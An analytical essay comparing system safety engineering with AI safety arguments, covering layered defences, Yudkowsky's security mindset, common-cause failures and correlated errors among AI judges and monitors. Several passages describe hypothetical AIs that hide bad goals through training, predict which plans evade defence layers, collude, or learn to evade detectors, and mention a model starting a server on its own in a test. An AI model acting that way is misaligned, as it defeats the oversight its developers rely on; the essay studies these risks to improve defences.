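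The bank is the clearest of these cases. Its risk department correctly found that a rise in interest rates would badly hurt its bond holdings, but nobody with authority wanted that result, and the bank changed the assumptions behind the calculation. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

Kroll and colleagues chose their examples from disasters, which weakens the list as evidence. Many companies are always in a rush and never have a fatal accident, and without them in the comparison, nobody can tell how much rushing raises the risk. The list is more useful as a checklist than as a way to predict accidents.

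Kroll and colleagues also give a successful example, site reliability engineering, which large internet companies use to keep complicated, constantly changing services running. Managers agree in advance how much downtime they will accept, and if a service exceeds that limit, new features have to wait. Leaders can overrule this, but doing so has consequences, including a written review afterwards. The example is meant to show that organisational remedies can work for software too. They concede that the practice suits companies with their own interest in reliability, since these companies lose money when a service goes down. An AI company that harms outsiders may lose much less, and in such cases Kroll and colleagues expect that regulators will have to apply the pressure.

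### Is AI too novel for safety science?

Kroll and colleagues accuse writers on AI safety of assuming that AI is "a completely novel or alien technology" and that they must therefore reinvent safety. Their examples are a 2008 work by the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and the 2021 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues.

The charge fits the 2021 paper badly. The best evidence for it is that Hendrycks and colleagues expected methods for software safety not to carry over to machine learning. But they warned only against relying "exclusively" on earlier engineering practice. They cited Leveson's book, drew a Swiss cheese diagram, and used Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and *Challenger* to show how hard safety engineering is. They also joked that nobody asks for "safe bridges", because people expect bridges to be safe, much as Kroll and colleagues observe that nobody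 talks about "responsible civil engineering".

Hendrycks's later work directly contradicts the charge, and Kroll and colleagues don't cite any of it. Hendrycks and Mazeika based their 2022 analysis on what they called "time-tested concepts" from systems safety. They adapted a control diagram from Leveson and described safety as "an emergent property" of a complex sociotechnical system, almost exactly Dobbe's position. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, also cites Perrow and Leveson, along with official reports on nuclear accidents. Perrow and Leveson are also on the reading list for the textbook's chapter on *Safety Engineering*. Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, announced the textbook in *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), where it wrote that making AI safe is "more than just a machine learning problem".

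Kroll and colleagues also make a stronger criticism, that AI safety research mostly tries to improve components. The 2021 paper defines its subject as machine learning research, so every project it proposes is technical, even those under "systemic safety". Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged that policy would be essential and explained that they were writing for technical readers. A year later, Hendrycks and Mazeika printed Leveson's diagram to show that many factors affect safety, but they didn't trace a hazard through it to find which control was missing.

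The two sides also agree more about novelty than the accusation suggests. Like Hendrycks, Dobbe warns against simply applying existing methods to AI, whose flexibility makes it hard to say what the constraints should be. Kroll and colleagues list as an open question whether STAMP must change for systems that learn from examples instead of following written instructions. There is little evidence to settle that question. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), by Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, found "surprisingly minimal empirical effort" on system-level hazard analysis for AI.

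### Two meanings of "sociotechnical"

Both sides call AI a sociotechnical system, but they often mean different things. Hendrycks and Mazeika use "sociotechnical" to describe the causes of accidents. They call a hazard "systemic" if it comes from the wider sociotechnical system or from social factors such as management and safety culture. Dobbe's basic definition is similar: an AI system consists of technical artefacts, people and institutions.

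Raji and Dobbe argue that safety also concerns power. They want a sociotechnical approach to consider who controls a system and to give the communities it affects a real way to object. In one of their examples, Netflix released customers' viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations, and customers sued over their privacy. *Concrete Problems* would treat this harm as a side effect the designer wanted to avoid, but Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have backed down without a law to force it. Kroll and colleagues say their argument is "about jurisdiction", meaning who gets to decide what counts as safe.

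A developer of face recognition might list misidentification as the loss to prevent, while for someone under surveillance the loss is being identified correctly. A company could model its managers, regulators and incentives in detail and still never consider that person, because the company chose which losses to list. Dobbe accepts that system safety doesn't prevent this by itself. Its models always impose somebody's view of the system, so he wants vulnerable people to help draw them up.

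Some of the dispute is about which subjects deserve attention. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* quotes an American advisory committee's warning that "a narrow view of AI safety" gives an incomplete picture. In a 2024 article that Kroll and colleagues quote, Ahmed and colleagues similarly wrote that the research community had "converged around a narrow set of technical solutions" and ignored work outside its own disciplines and ideology. Hendrycks and Mazeika's borrowing from Leveson is a single counterexample, and they had complained, as critics outside the community did, that researchers on existential risk did hazard analysis badly.

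### Extinction as a loss

Kroll and colleagues "reject questions of risk 'from AI'", whether the risk is supposed to come from AI as a disaster in itself or from inventions that don't exist yet. Their first reason is that risk comes from components interacting in a particular system, so an engineer can't analyse "AI" in general. Their second is that they want researchers to concentrate on present harms, especially to people who are already marginalised.

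The first reason doesn't support the second. A system safety analysis starts with whatever losses people want to avoid, and the method doesn't limit their size. If the loss is human extinction, a hazard might be that an AI system can operate equipment capable of killing on that scale while nobody can stop it. The analyst would ask who is supposed to prevent that state (perhaps the developer's security staff, a cloud provider and a regulator) and what each can observe. Dobbe's chapter lists the ways control can then go wrong: someone takes an unsafe action, fails to act, acts at the wrong time, or stops too soon or too late. The danger in this analysis comes from interactions in a whole system, as Kroll and colleagues require.

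Hendrycks and colleagues gave the real example of nuclear weapons in 2021. The weapons were dependable throughout the Cold War, but misunderstandings and political turmoil led to several close calls. Improving the weapons themselves would not have removed that danger. This example is a system-level account of an extreme loss, and it appears in the paper that Kroll and colleagues cite as evidence of ignoring safety science.

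In one respect, system safety sets a stricter standard for such losses than Hendrycks does. Kroll and colleagues distinguish safety, which aims to avoid a loss in every foreseen state, from risk management, which aims to keep the probability of a loss below some tolerable level. By that distinction, Hendrycks's target of a 0.01% chance of catastrophe per century is risk management rather than safety.

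The reply works best for systems whose parts analysts can describe, such as the AI agents a company already uses in its own research. For an AI that nobody has built, analysts can't be sure which controls would still work, and they can't fully meet Raji and Dobbe's demand that researchers test their ideas against real cases. This is a reason to be modest about the results, but not to leave the loss off the list. Some scholars who want AI safety to return to its engineering roots agree. *AI Safety for Everyone*, which reviewed 383 papers, still counts extreme risks as important.

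The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold the system view and reject the focus on extinction for a different reason. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they pointed out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information showing whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so the defences against fraud have to be elsewhere, such as in email filters. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that organisations will hand over important decisions gradually, after a system has proved itself on lesser ones. A machine that caused harm by following its orders too literally would fail those early tests long before it had the power to kill everyone.

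This is a prediction about how organisations will behave, and the system view doesn't guarantee it. It depends on companies holding back until they have good reason to trust a system, and on managers listening when a test goes badly. Kroll and colleagues' six lessons give reasons why companies and managers might not do these things.

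## The alignment theorists' objection: accidents do not search for weaknesses

Hendrycks and the system safety scholars disagree about where to draw the system's boundary, but they agree that lessons from plane crashes and chemical leaks apply to AI. Some alignment theorists doubt that these lessons apply to an AI more capable than the people running it. Water leaked into the tank at Bhopal by accident, because someone had left out a disc, whereas a capable AI with the wrong goal might study the defences and choose a plan that gets past all of them. If so, developers can't use a layer's failure rate in ordinary use to infer how well it would hold against that AI.

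The best-known version of this argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who took the idea from computer security.

### Chance and selection

Yudkowsky illustrates the difference between accidents and attacks in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a philanthropist and a security professional. In one example, a program accepts one-kilobyte inputs, and 10¹⁰⁰ of the roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs make it misbehave. If a billion random inputs arrived every second, the first bad one would take about 10²²⁹¹ seconds on average, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. On Hendrycks and Mazeika's scale, the program has 2,300 nines of reliability. But an attacker who understands the program may be able to work out a bad input and send it immediately.

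Yudkowsky thinks optimisation matters here, not hostility. Any process that selects strongly for some outcome can push a system into states its designers never considered. The program that learned to play the boat racing game was not hostile to its designers, but it still exploited the gap between their scoring rule and what they wanted.

*AI safety mindset*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes the difference in terms of logic. A bridge engineer has to find a design that stands up, while a security engineer has to find one that withstands every possible attack, which is harder to do and harder to confirm. A bridge must also survive whatever winds it meets, but the wind doesn't blow harder on a part of the bridge because that part is weak.

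Layered defences are less effective against an AI that searches for weaknesses than against accidents. Hendrycks's three layers let through one dangerous event in 1,000. Suppose that one in 1,000 of an AI's possible plans would get past all three, and that the AI can predict which ones would. If it considers 1,000 plans, it has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and if it considers 10,000, it is almost certain to find one. A fourth layer that stopped 90% of the remaining events would cut accidents to a tenth. Against an AI that considers 10,000 plans, the same layer would cut the AI's chance of finding a plan that works only from nearly 100% to 63%. The AI could restore its original chance by considering ten times as many plans.

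An attacker who makes thousands of real attempts leaves evidence, but the AI discards these plans when it predicts they will fail, so no monitor detects them. The argument therefore assumes that the AI knows the defences well enough to predict what they will stop. If the AI had to test its plans for real, and the company switched it off the first time a layer blocked one, its chance of success would be only 0.1%, as Hendrycks's multiplication implies.

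### Security mindset

The phrase "security mindset" comes from the security expert Bruce Schneier. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), he describes opening an ant farm with a friend. The box contained a card for ordering the ants, and the friend was surprised that a company would send them by mail. Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone whose address he wrote on the card.

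In his dialogue, Yudkowsky calls imagining attacks like this "ordinary paranoia", the easier half of security mindset. A programmer with ordinary paranoia will realise that someone might steal the file of users' passwords, and will encrypt the file and hide the key elsewhere. The harder half is to look for assumptions that might be wrong and design the system so that it doesn't need them. The computer can still decrypt the passwords, so the programmer is assuming that nobody else can make it do so. It would be better to store only a "hash" of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse, so that a thief who reads the file still doesn't have the passwords. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they type and checks whether the result matches the stored hash.

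Yudkowsky uses the same example to criticise layered defences. The programmer could encrypt the key with a second key, and so on up to seven keys in seven hiding places. But someone who has found the first two has probably discovered a way to read the whole disk, and the code that hides the fourth key may contain the flaw that made this possible. He also imagines an amateur who applies twenty home-made codes in sequence, thinking that they can't all be breakable, and an intern at the US National Security Agency who breaks them in an afternoon. Yudkowsky wants one main defence that is supposed to be unassailable, "not a series of weaker fences".

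Arbital gives a historical example of an addition that weakened a cipher. The German Enigma machine scrambled letters with three rotating wheels. In 1926 its makers added a reflector that sent each letter back through the wheels. This made the code more complicated, but it also meant that no letter could ever stand for itself, which codebreakers found extremely useful.

Leveson also distrusts added complexity, as her example of the NASA aircraft with two control programs shows. Yudkowsky still thinks fallback layers can be wise if they don't make the system harder to understand. In his password example, the designer hashes the passwords, restricts access to the file in case the hash has a secret flaw, and takes a further precaution against weak passwords. He and Hendrycks disagree over whether several mediocre defences can replace a good one.

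### A more capable opponent

Yudkowsky applies this thinking to AI later in the dialogue. When someone had told him that an AI was unlikely to improve itself dangerously fast while running overnight, he replied that developers shouldn't have to guess. They should have the system measure its own improvement and stop at a set limit until a programmer approves, and make it wait for permission before using any new ability. A safety engineer would recognise this as a fail-safe. It resembles the lift brake more than a kill switch does, because nobody has to react in time.

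But Yudkowsky doesn't think fail-safes can rescue a bad design. If an AI would harm people as soon as it became powerful enough, he thinks its developers should build a different AI instead of trying to block every route to harm. This argument applies to the second line of defence that Shah and colleagues proposed at Google DeepMind, which is meant to prevent harm even if the model's goals are bad. Arbital accepts that an AI won't be an adversary if its developers get everything right, but in that case the second line isn't needed.

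Yudkowsky gives more specific reasons for pessimism in *AGI Ruin*. One is that training an AI to stop having thoughts that a detector flags partly teaches it to have better thoughts and partly teaches it to have bad ones that are harder to detect. The detector might miss few bad thoughts before this training and many afterwards, so its earlier failure rate would understate its later one.

Another reason is that human reviewers can't consider every option that a more capable system considers. Yudkowsky compares them to someone in the thirteenth century who could study every part of a correct design for an air conditioner and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on physics they don't know. He expects confinement to work only on relatively weak AIs.

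He also thinks tests on weaker systems may be a poor guide to stronger ones. Some problems, such as an AI behaving well to deceive its developers, might not appear until the AI is very capable, and a rapid gain in ability could defeat many safeguards at once. Because he believes humanity won't get a second try, he sees little room for the usual practice of improving defences after they fail.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that training shapes an AI's goals only indirectly. Evolution favoured people who sought energy-rich food, but those people acquired a taste for sweetness, and their descendants invented a sweetener with no energy in it. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AIs to pursue their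 goals persistently. In one test, OpenAI's model o1 had to retrieve files from a server that the testers had forgotten to start, and it found a way to start the server itself.

When people ask exactly how an AI would win, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the contest to chess. Anyone can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat a human, even without being able to predict its moves. This is a good reply to a developer who thinks the defences are adequate because nobody on the team can find a way past them. But both sides in chess start with the same pieces, and a grandmaster could beat Stockfish if it had to play without its queen. Developers who restrict an AI's access are trying to give it a similar handicap, and the comparison can't show whether that handicap would be large enough.

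Yudkowsky partly anticipates this point in *AGI Ruin*. He allows that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at a game as simple as noughts and crosses, but thinks the real world, and human minds in particular, are far too complicated and poorly understood for that to be much comfort. This is a reason to keep an AI's task and surroundings as simple as possible. It also suggests that the most useful systems, which must deal with people and do complicated work, will be the hardest to restrict.

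### One dependable solution or many layers

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, call the search for a single extremely dependable technique the "unitary model of AI safety". They think defence in depth is better, because preventing catastrophe takes a very high level of safety, which no known technique provides on its own. In one experiment they cite, several standard training methods together failed to remove a hidden "backdoor" that made a model misbehave whenever its prompt contained a particular trigger. They add that every technique relies on fallible people and equipment, which limits how dependable it can be.

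They show the advantage of layers by multiplying failure rates, as Hendrycks does. If ten techniques each fail independently 10% of the time, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) likewise predicts that making AI safe will take layers of defence and a lot of work on safety infrastructure before and after release, rather than one brilliant idea.

These are good reasons to doubt that developers will have a single dependable technique, but they don't show that layers would be enough without one. Dung and Mai's figure of one in ten billion applies to failures that happen by chance. If an AI could search through plans and predict which would succeed, the figure would instead measure how long it needed to search. Yudkowsky could accept everything they write about the weakness of individual techniques and conclude that nobody should build the system.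 He was already very pessimistic by April 2022. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that on the first of that month he wrote, in what was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem.

The single-solution view doesn't have to demand perfection, though Hendrycks's criticism of "solving alignment" suggests that it does. The online resources for Chapter 10 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* define the challenge as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without a catastrophe. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that he would accept a powerful AI that did some vital task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in getting from near-certain extinction to that level of risk, and that a little more effort would then probably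 reduce the chance to under 5%.

The two sides disagree mainly about how effort changes the risk. Hendrycks expects each improvement to help, while Yudkowsky expects the risk to stay close to 100% until developers are near a solution.

### Raising the cost of an attack

Hendrycks and Mazeika did consider intelligent attackers. They define a threat as a hazard "with intent to exploit a vulnerability", so a thief is a threat but a leaking pipe is not. They propose countering threats by removing weaknesses so that attacks take more resources. They note that the military and computer security specialists do this against powerful opponents, and they expect it to work even against "hypothetical strong AI optimizers".

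Their definition requires intent, so it is narrower than Yudkowsky's concern. A program that games its score doesn't intend to exploit anything, which makes it an ordinary hazard under this definition, but it finds gaps as an attacker would. The strategy of making weaknesses harder to exploit doesn't depend on the definition, because removing a weakness helps against both such programs and deliberate attackers.

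How much extra layers help depends on how many plans the AI can consider. In the earlier example, each extra layer makes the AI consider ten times as many plans. If the company's next model can consider a hundred times as many as the last, the company needs two more layers of the same quality to keep up. Extra layers protect people as long as the defenders can add them faster than the AI's abilities grow, but they do very little if the AI is so capable that the extra search is trivial.

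Making attacks harder or riskier also affects an AI differently than a burglar, who can rob the house next door instead. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect that it can push an adversary to behave better, which makes sense if good behaviour gets the AI much of what it wants. An AI whose goal conflicts with everything its developers would allow has no such alternative. The chance of discovery may be the most effective deterrent for such an AI, since a failed attempt could lead its developers to retrain it or switch it off. But this deters only an AI that is unsure of success, which again means one that isn't too far ahead of the people watching it.

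### Security engineers and Leveson's school

Layers of defence can still be useful against an intelligent opponent. Banks and armies routinely rely on them without assuming that every layer will hold. An outer layer may only delay or reveal intruders, but that gives the defenders time to respond.

The precedent is weaker when the attacker is much more capable than the defenders. Human burglars and hackers are usually about as clever as the people trying to stop them, and those people have had decades to learn from earlier attacks. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky's sequel to his dialogue, distinguishes simple internet systems, whose builders can look up standard defences, from systems so new that the builders have to invent their own. Someone guarding a highly capable AI would also have to invent new defences.

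Leveson's school has a more fundamental reply, because it extended its method to security. In the 2010s, William Young and Leveson adapted STPA, her method of hazard analysis, into STPA-Sec. The analyst still starts with the losses to prevent and the states that could lead to them, and only later considers who or what might cause those states. If a pump must never run while a valve is closed, the constraint is the same whether a programming error or an intruder starts the pump. Weaver similarly told students in *This Is The End*, a lecture for a Berkeley computer security course, that safety and security both aim to preserve a system's properties under all conditions. On this account, the only real difference is whether chance or a deliberate adversary disturbs them.

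This reply weakens the contrast between engineering and security. Yudkowsky's objection is strong against fault trees and nines of reliability, which rely on the frequency of failures, but weaker against an analyst who asks which states the system must never enter, because that question doesn't involve frequencies. This approach is also close to what Yudkowsky recommends. Hashing passwords makes theft of the password file less dangerous without predicting how a thief might steal it, and a good safety constraint likewise works without a complete list of causes.

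But someone or something has to enforce the constraint. Dobbe's conditions for control, especially the need for an accurate model, are hard to meet for an AI that can do things its controllers haven't thought of. Kroll and colleagues' definition of safety covers only foreseen states, so it leaves out the ones Yudkowsky worries about, which only the AI foresees. STPA-Sec can therefore help as long as controllers understand the AI's options well enough to constrain them. A physical limit, such as leaving a computer without network hardware, requires less understanding than a software monitor, so it should remain useful when the gap between what the AI and its controllers can foresee is somewhat larger.

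### Acting before the gap opens

Safety layers may also be useful early, while an AI is still too weak to defeat them. An AI with a bad goal might pursue it clumsily, and its developers could then investigate or change course. This requires a period when the AI can misbehave noticeably but cannot yet succeed.

Some alignment methods may depend on such gradual progress. Dung and Mai examined seven techniques and judged that extreme or sudden gains in capability could defeat four. One is training on people's ratings, because people can't reliably rate the truth of statements far beyond their understanding. Another is weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Developers could repeat this with each generation, so that no person would have to supervise a superintelligence directly. However, one large jump in capability could leave a supervisor too weak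 to train its successor. Small risks of error could also add up. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing on the right goals, the chance that they survived ten generations would be about 90%.

Dung and Mai thought two techniques would hold up better. One is representation engineering. Researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. Dung and Mai expect this to work on models of any ability, but warn that it may train a model to deceive more effectively, which is close to Yudkowsky's point about detectors. They describe the whole analysis as exploratory, and it relies more on argument than experiment.

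*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* offers some support for a gradual transition. It notes that the most advanced AI systems have uneven abilities, and predicts that there will be no single moment when AI becomes generally capable. Developers might then see an AI misbehave in areas where it is still weak. But the essay predicts no clear gap between the arrival of AI that can do expert research by itself and the widespread use of powerful AI agents. Developers who hope that the research AI will find a way to control the agents may have very little time.

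Yudkowsky answers that an AI clever enough to deceive its developers would have a reason to behave well until it could win, so the absence of clumsy attempts would prove little. To succeed, the AI would have to recognise its own weakness and hide its goal throughout training and testing, while its developers would need to notice only one mistake. The longer the AI has to hide its goal, the better the developers' chances of catching it. If that period lasts only a few days, or if the AI can already hide its goal when it first acquires one, early layers offer much less protection.

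Catching the AI also doesn't solve the problem. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky points out that developers can discover a bad goal in a moderately capable system without learning how to build a more capable system that lacks one, and a less careful competitor may continue anyway. An early warning helps if developers can fix the problem before they go further, or if they and their competitors are willing to stop.

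## Do layers of defence fail independently?

Layers of defence can fail together even if nobody is searching for gaps in them, because they may share a weakness. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami flooded the backup generators of several reactors.

Hendrycks's three layers, which each miss 10% of dangerous cases, together miss only 0.1% if they fail independently. Suppose instead that 2% of cases have something in common that defeats every layer, such as being written in a language that none of the layers handles well. If each layer still misses 10% overall, it must miss about 8.2% of the remaining cases, because

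0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816 ≈ 0.10

The share of cases that gets past all three layers is then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816³ ≈ 0.0205

The probability that all three layers fail is 2.05%, about twenty times the figure for independent layers, but testing the layers one at a time would give the same results in both cases. On Hendrycks and Mazeika's scale, the three layers together have 1.7 nines of reliability instead of three.

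Nearly all of the 2.05% comes from the shared weakness. A fourth layer with the same weakness would cut the total only to 2.004%, whereas halving the shared weakness would cut it to 1.07%.

Multiplying failure rates works if each rate refers to cases that the earlier layers have missed. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues define their three probabilities this way, and Hendrycks in effect does the same when he assumes that each new layer removes about 90% of the remaining risk. But layers with a shared weakness are unlikely to each remove that much. In the example, the first layer stops 90% of dangerous cases, the second stops only 73% of those that reach it, and the third only 23%.

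### The beta factor

Engineers usually measure shared failures with a number called the beta factor. They divide a component's failure rate λ into independent failures and common-cause failures, which disable every component in the group:

λ = λ_ind + λ_ccf

The beta factor, β = λ_ccf / λ, is the share of a layer's failure rate that comes from common causes. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits the model to Fleming and says it is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. In the example above, the shared weakness accounts for 2 of the 10 percentage points that each layer misses, so β is 20%.

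A small beta factor matters more as the layers get better. If three layers each miss 10% of cases and β is 1%, all three miss about 0.2% of cases, twice the rate if they failed independently. If each layer misses only 1%, the same β makes the joint rate about a hundred times the independent rate. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, makes the same point about pairs of barriers. It recommends barriers that work in different ways, such as by using separate power sources or measuring different things. A cooling failure can show up in the flow, the pressure or the temperature, so if one type of sensor is faulty, the others may still detect the failure. An AI developer could combine a monitor that reads a model's output, another that reads its internal activity, and limits on access that don't depend on anyone's judgement.

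To estimate β, engineers need to know why components fail together. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), on digital control systems in nuclear power plants, distinguishes the cause of a failure from the "coupling factor" that lets it affect several components. Suppose a company's refusal training and output filter both let dangerous requests through when the user presents them as fiction. The fictional framing is the cause, and the coupling factor might be that the company trained both layers on the same examples. Some methods estimate β by scoring a design on features like these, so engineers don't need a long record of failures.

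The nuclear industry also keeps a record of common-cause failures. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory search failure reports for these events and enter them in a database, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses to estimate the parameters of its risk models. When a deficiency in one component could also have affected its backups, analysts adjust the estimated probability of a common-cause failure. The NRC says this possibility often accounts for a substantial part of a deficiency's seriousness. AI companies could adopt a similar practice. If someone finds a way round a model's refusals, the company should check whether the same trick works on its filters, and trust the combination less until it knows.

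The beta factor simplifies by assuming that a common cause disables the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* compares models that match for every pair of components but differ for larger groups. In the three-layer example, about 2.65% of cases get past any given pair of layers. If an analyst knew only that and each layer's 10% miss rate, the share of cases that get past all three could be anywhere from zero to about 2.65%.

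Analyses of existential risk from AI do not seem to have adopted the beta factor. Dung and Mai come closest, since shared failure is their subject, but they calculate only the two extremes. All ten of their layers would fail together once in ten billion times if the failures were independent, and once in ten times if they coincided perfectly. With a β of 20%, all ten would fail together about once in fifty times. Nobody knows the right value for AI safety methods, but an analyst who stated one would give critics a specific number to dispute.

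### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai examined whether the conditions that would defeat one alignment technique would also defeat others. Their seven techniques include training on people's ratings, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering. The other four are:

- AI feedback, in which a model rates another model's answers against a written set of rules.
- Debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner.
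- Iterated amplification, in which a person divides a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, then uses the results to train a stronger AI.
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions but not pursue goals or act in the world.

They then listed seven conditions that might defeat techniques of several kinds, and went through every combination, arguing from published research and from how each technique works. For example, two debaters might collude to mislead the judge, but training on people's ratings doesn't depend on one AI checking another. Their table gives these verdicts:

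| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost or the loss of performance | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human ratings, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human ratings, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
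| AIs collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training makes a model misbehave widely, as when researchers trained models to write insecure code | Human ratings, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Checking a task is not much easier than doing it | Human ratings, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

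Human ratings, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share five of the seven conditions. They are also the cheapest techniques to add to companies' existing training methods, so a developer who just combines them may get little extra protection. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses but cost the most. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed than companies to pursue them.

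Among the more affordable techniques, debate and representation engineering share the fewest failure conditions. According to the table, only the last condition would defeat both. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on combining them. Combining them may be difficult, however, because debate assumes that a model acquires its abilities and its good behaviour in the same process, whereas today's models acquire most of their abilities before alignment training begins.

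They also argue that a technique with unusual weaknesses can be more useful than a more dependable one. Suppose a developer already has a layer that misses 10% of cases. If a second layer also misses 10%, half of them for a reason it shares with the first, about 5.3% of cases would get past both. With a second layer that misses 20% for unrelated reasons, 2% would.

The verdicts are uncertain, and some conflict. Dung and Mai's table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that AIs working on separate parts of a task may be prone to both. Their discussion gives early deception as representation engineering's only weakness, although the table and their earlier analysis also list poor generalisation. The omission matters because poor generalisation is the weakness that representation engineering shares with debate.

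The analysis also doesn't give the probability of any condition or how often a technique would fail under it, both of which are needed to calculate a joint failure rate. If there were a 5% chance that models learn early to fake good behaviour, and this would defeat every layer a developer has, the chance of total failure would be at least 5% however many such layers there were. The failures would also last longer than those caused by a power cut that disables several pumps for an afternoon. A model that had learned to deceive its trainers would continue to do so, and models trained on its output might learn to do the same.

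Dung and Mai consider only ways of making a model behave well. They leave out monitoring, testing and governance, which they think are promising partly because they work so differently. Google DeepMind describes two lines of defence, and Dung and Mai compare options only for the first, so their results can't show whether the second would fail at the same time.

### When one model checks another

Developers use language models to rate answers, filter requests and monitor other models. It therefore matters whether the checker makes the same mistakes as the model it checks, and researchers have measured this.

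*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though the two have no publicly stated connection.

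Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges. Each judge overrated weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It also underrated stronger models, because it gave them no credit for correctly answering questions it got wrong itself. A company that uses one model to supervise a more capable one could have the second problem where it most needs reliable supervision.

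*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable, and that harder questions explained little of this trend. It warns that as models' mistakes become harder for humans to spot, people will rely more on AI checkers, which will also become more likely to miss those mistakes.

To express this dependence as a number of judges, researchers use the formula

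n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges, ρ is the average correlation between their errors, and n_eff is the number of independent judges that would provide as much information. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent judges, and adding more models like them could never raise the figure above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Human annotators came out at between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure, depending on the dataset. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, so some of the models' shared errors may have been reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

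Newer and better models still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. The three models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. When one model was wrong, each of the others was also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with about 8% if their errors were independent. As a beta factor, this would mean that more than half of each model's errors had a shared cause. On a second set of questions, about safety, the models were right only 71% of the time, and their errors were just as strongly correlated.

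Using a competitor's model as a checker may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company. Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), with a correlation of only 0.07. On their average figures, two leading models would both be wrong in about 5.5% of cases, while a leading model and a small one would both be wrong in about 4.8%, even though the small one alone is wrong a third of the time. However, many of the small model's objections would be mistaken.

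Much of this research is about voting, but a safety system can let any single layer block an action, in which case a dangerous action succeeds only if every layer misses it. Kohli's judges were wrong on about 32% of items on average and all wrong together on 5.1%, so if any one of them could block an action, they would do about as well as two or three independent judges. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the difference between vetoes and votes more clearly. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%.

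Extra checkers can therefore help a good deal when each has a veto, though much less than you would expect from multiplying their error rates. They also raise more false alarms. These tests used exam questions and choices between answers, so the correlations could be quite different for monitors looking for sabotage.

### When one layer weakens another

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson objects that Reason's Swiss cheese model treats the alignment of holes as a rare coincidence. If an analyst had multiplied the probabilities of each safety measure at Bhopal being missing or out of action, the disaster would have looked almost impossible. Leveson argues that these failures were connected because they came from the same management decisions. Reason counts managers' decisions among the sources of holes, so his model allows for a common cause, but it doesn't prompt analysts to look for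 one.

Picturing layers of defence as separate slices also leaves out controls that weaken together over time, and accidents in which every part does its job but the parts interact badly, as Leveson thinks happened on the Mars Polar Lander.

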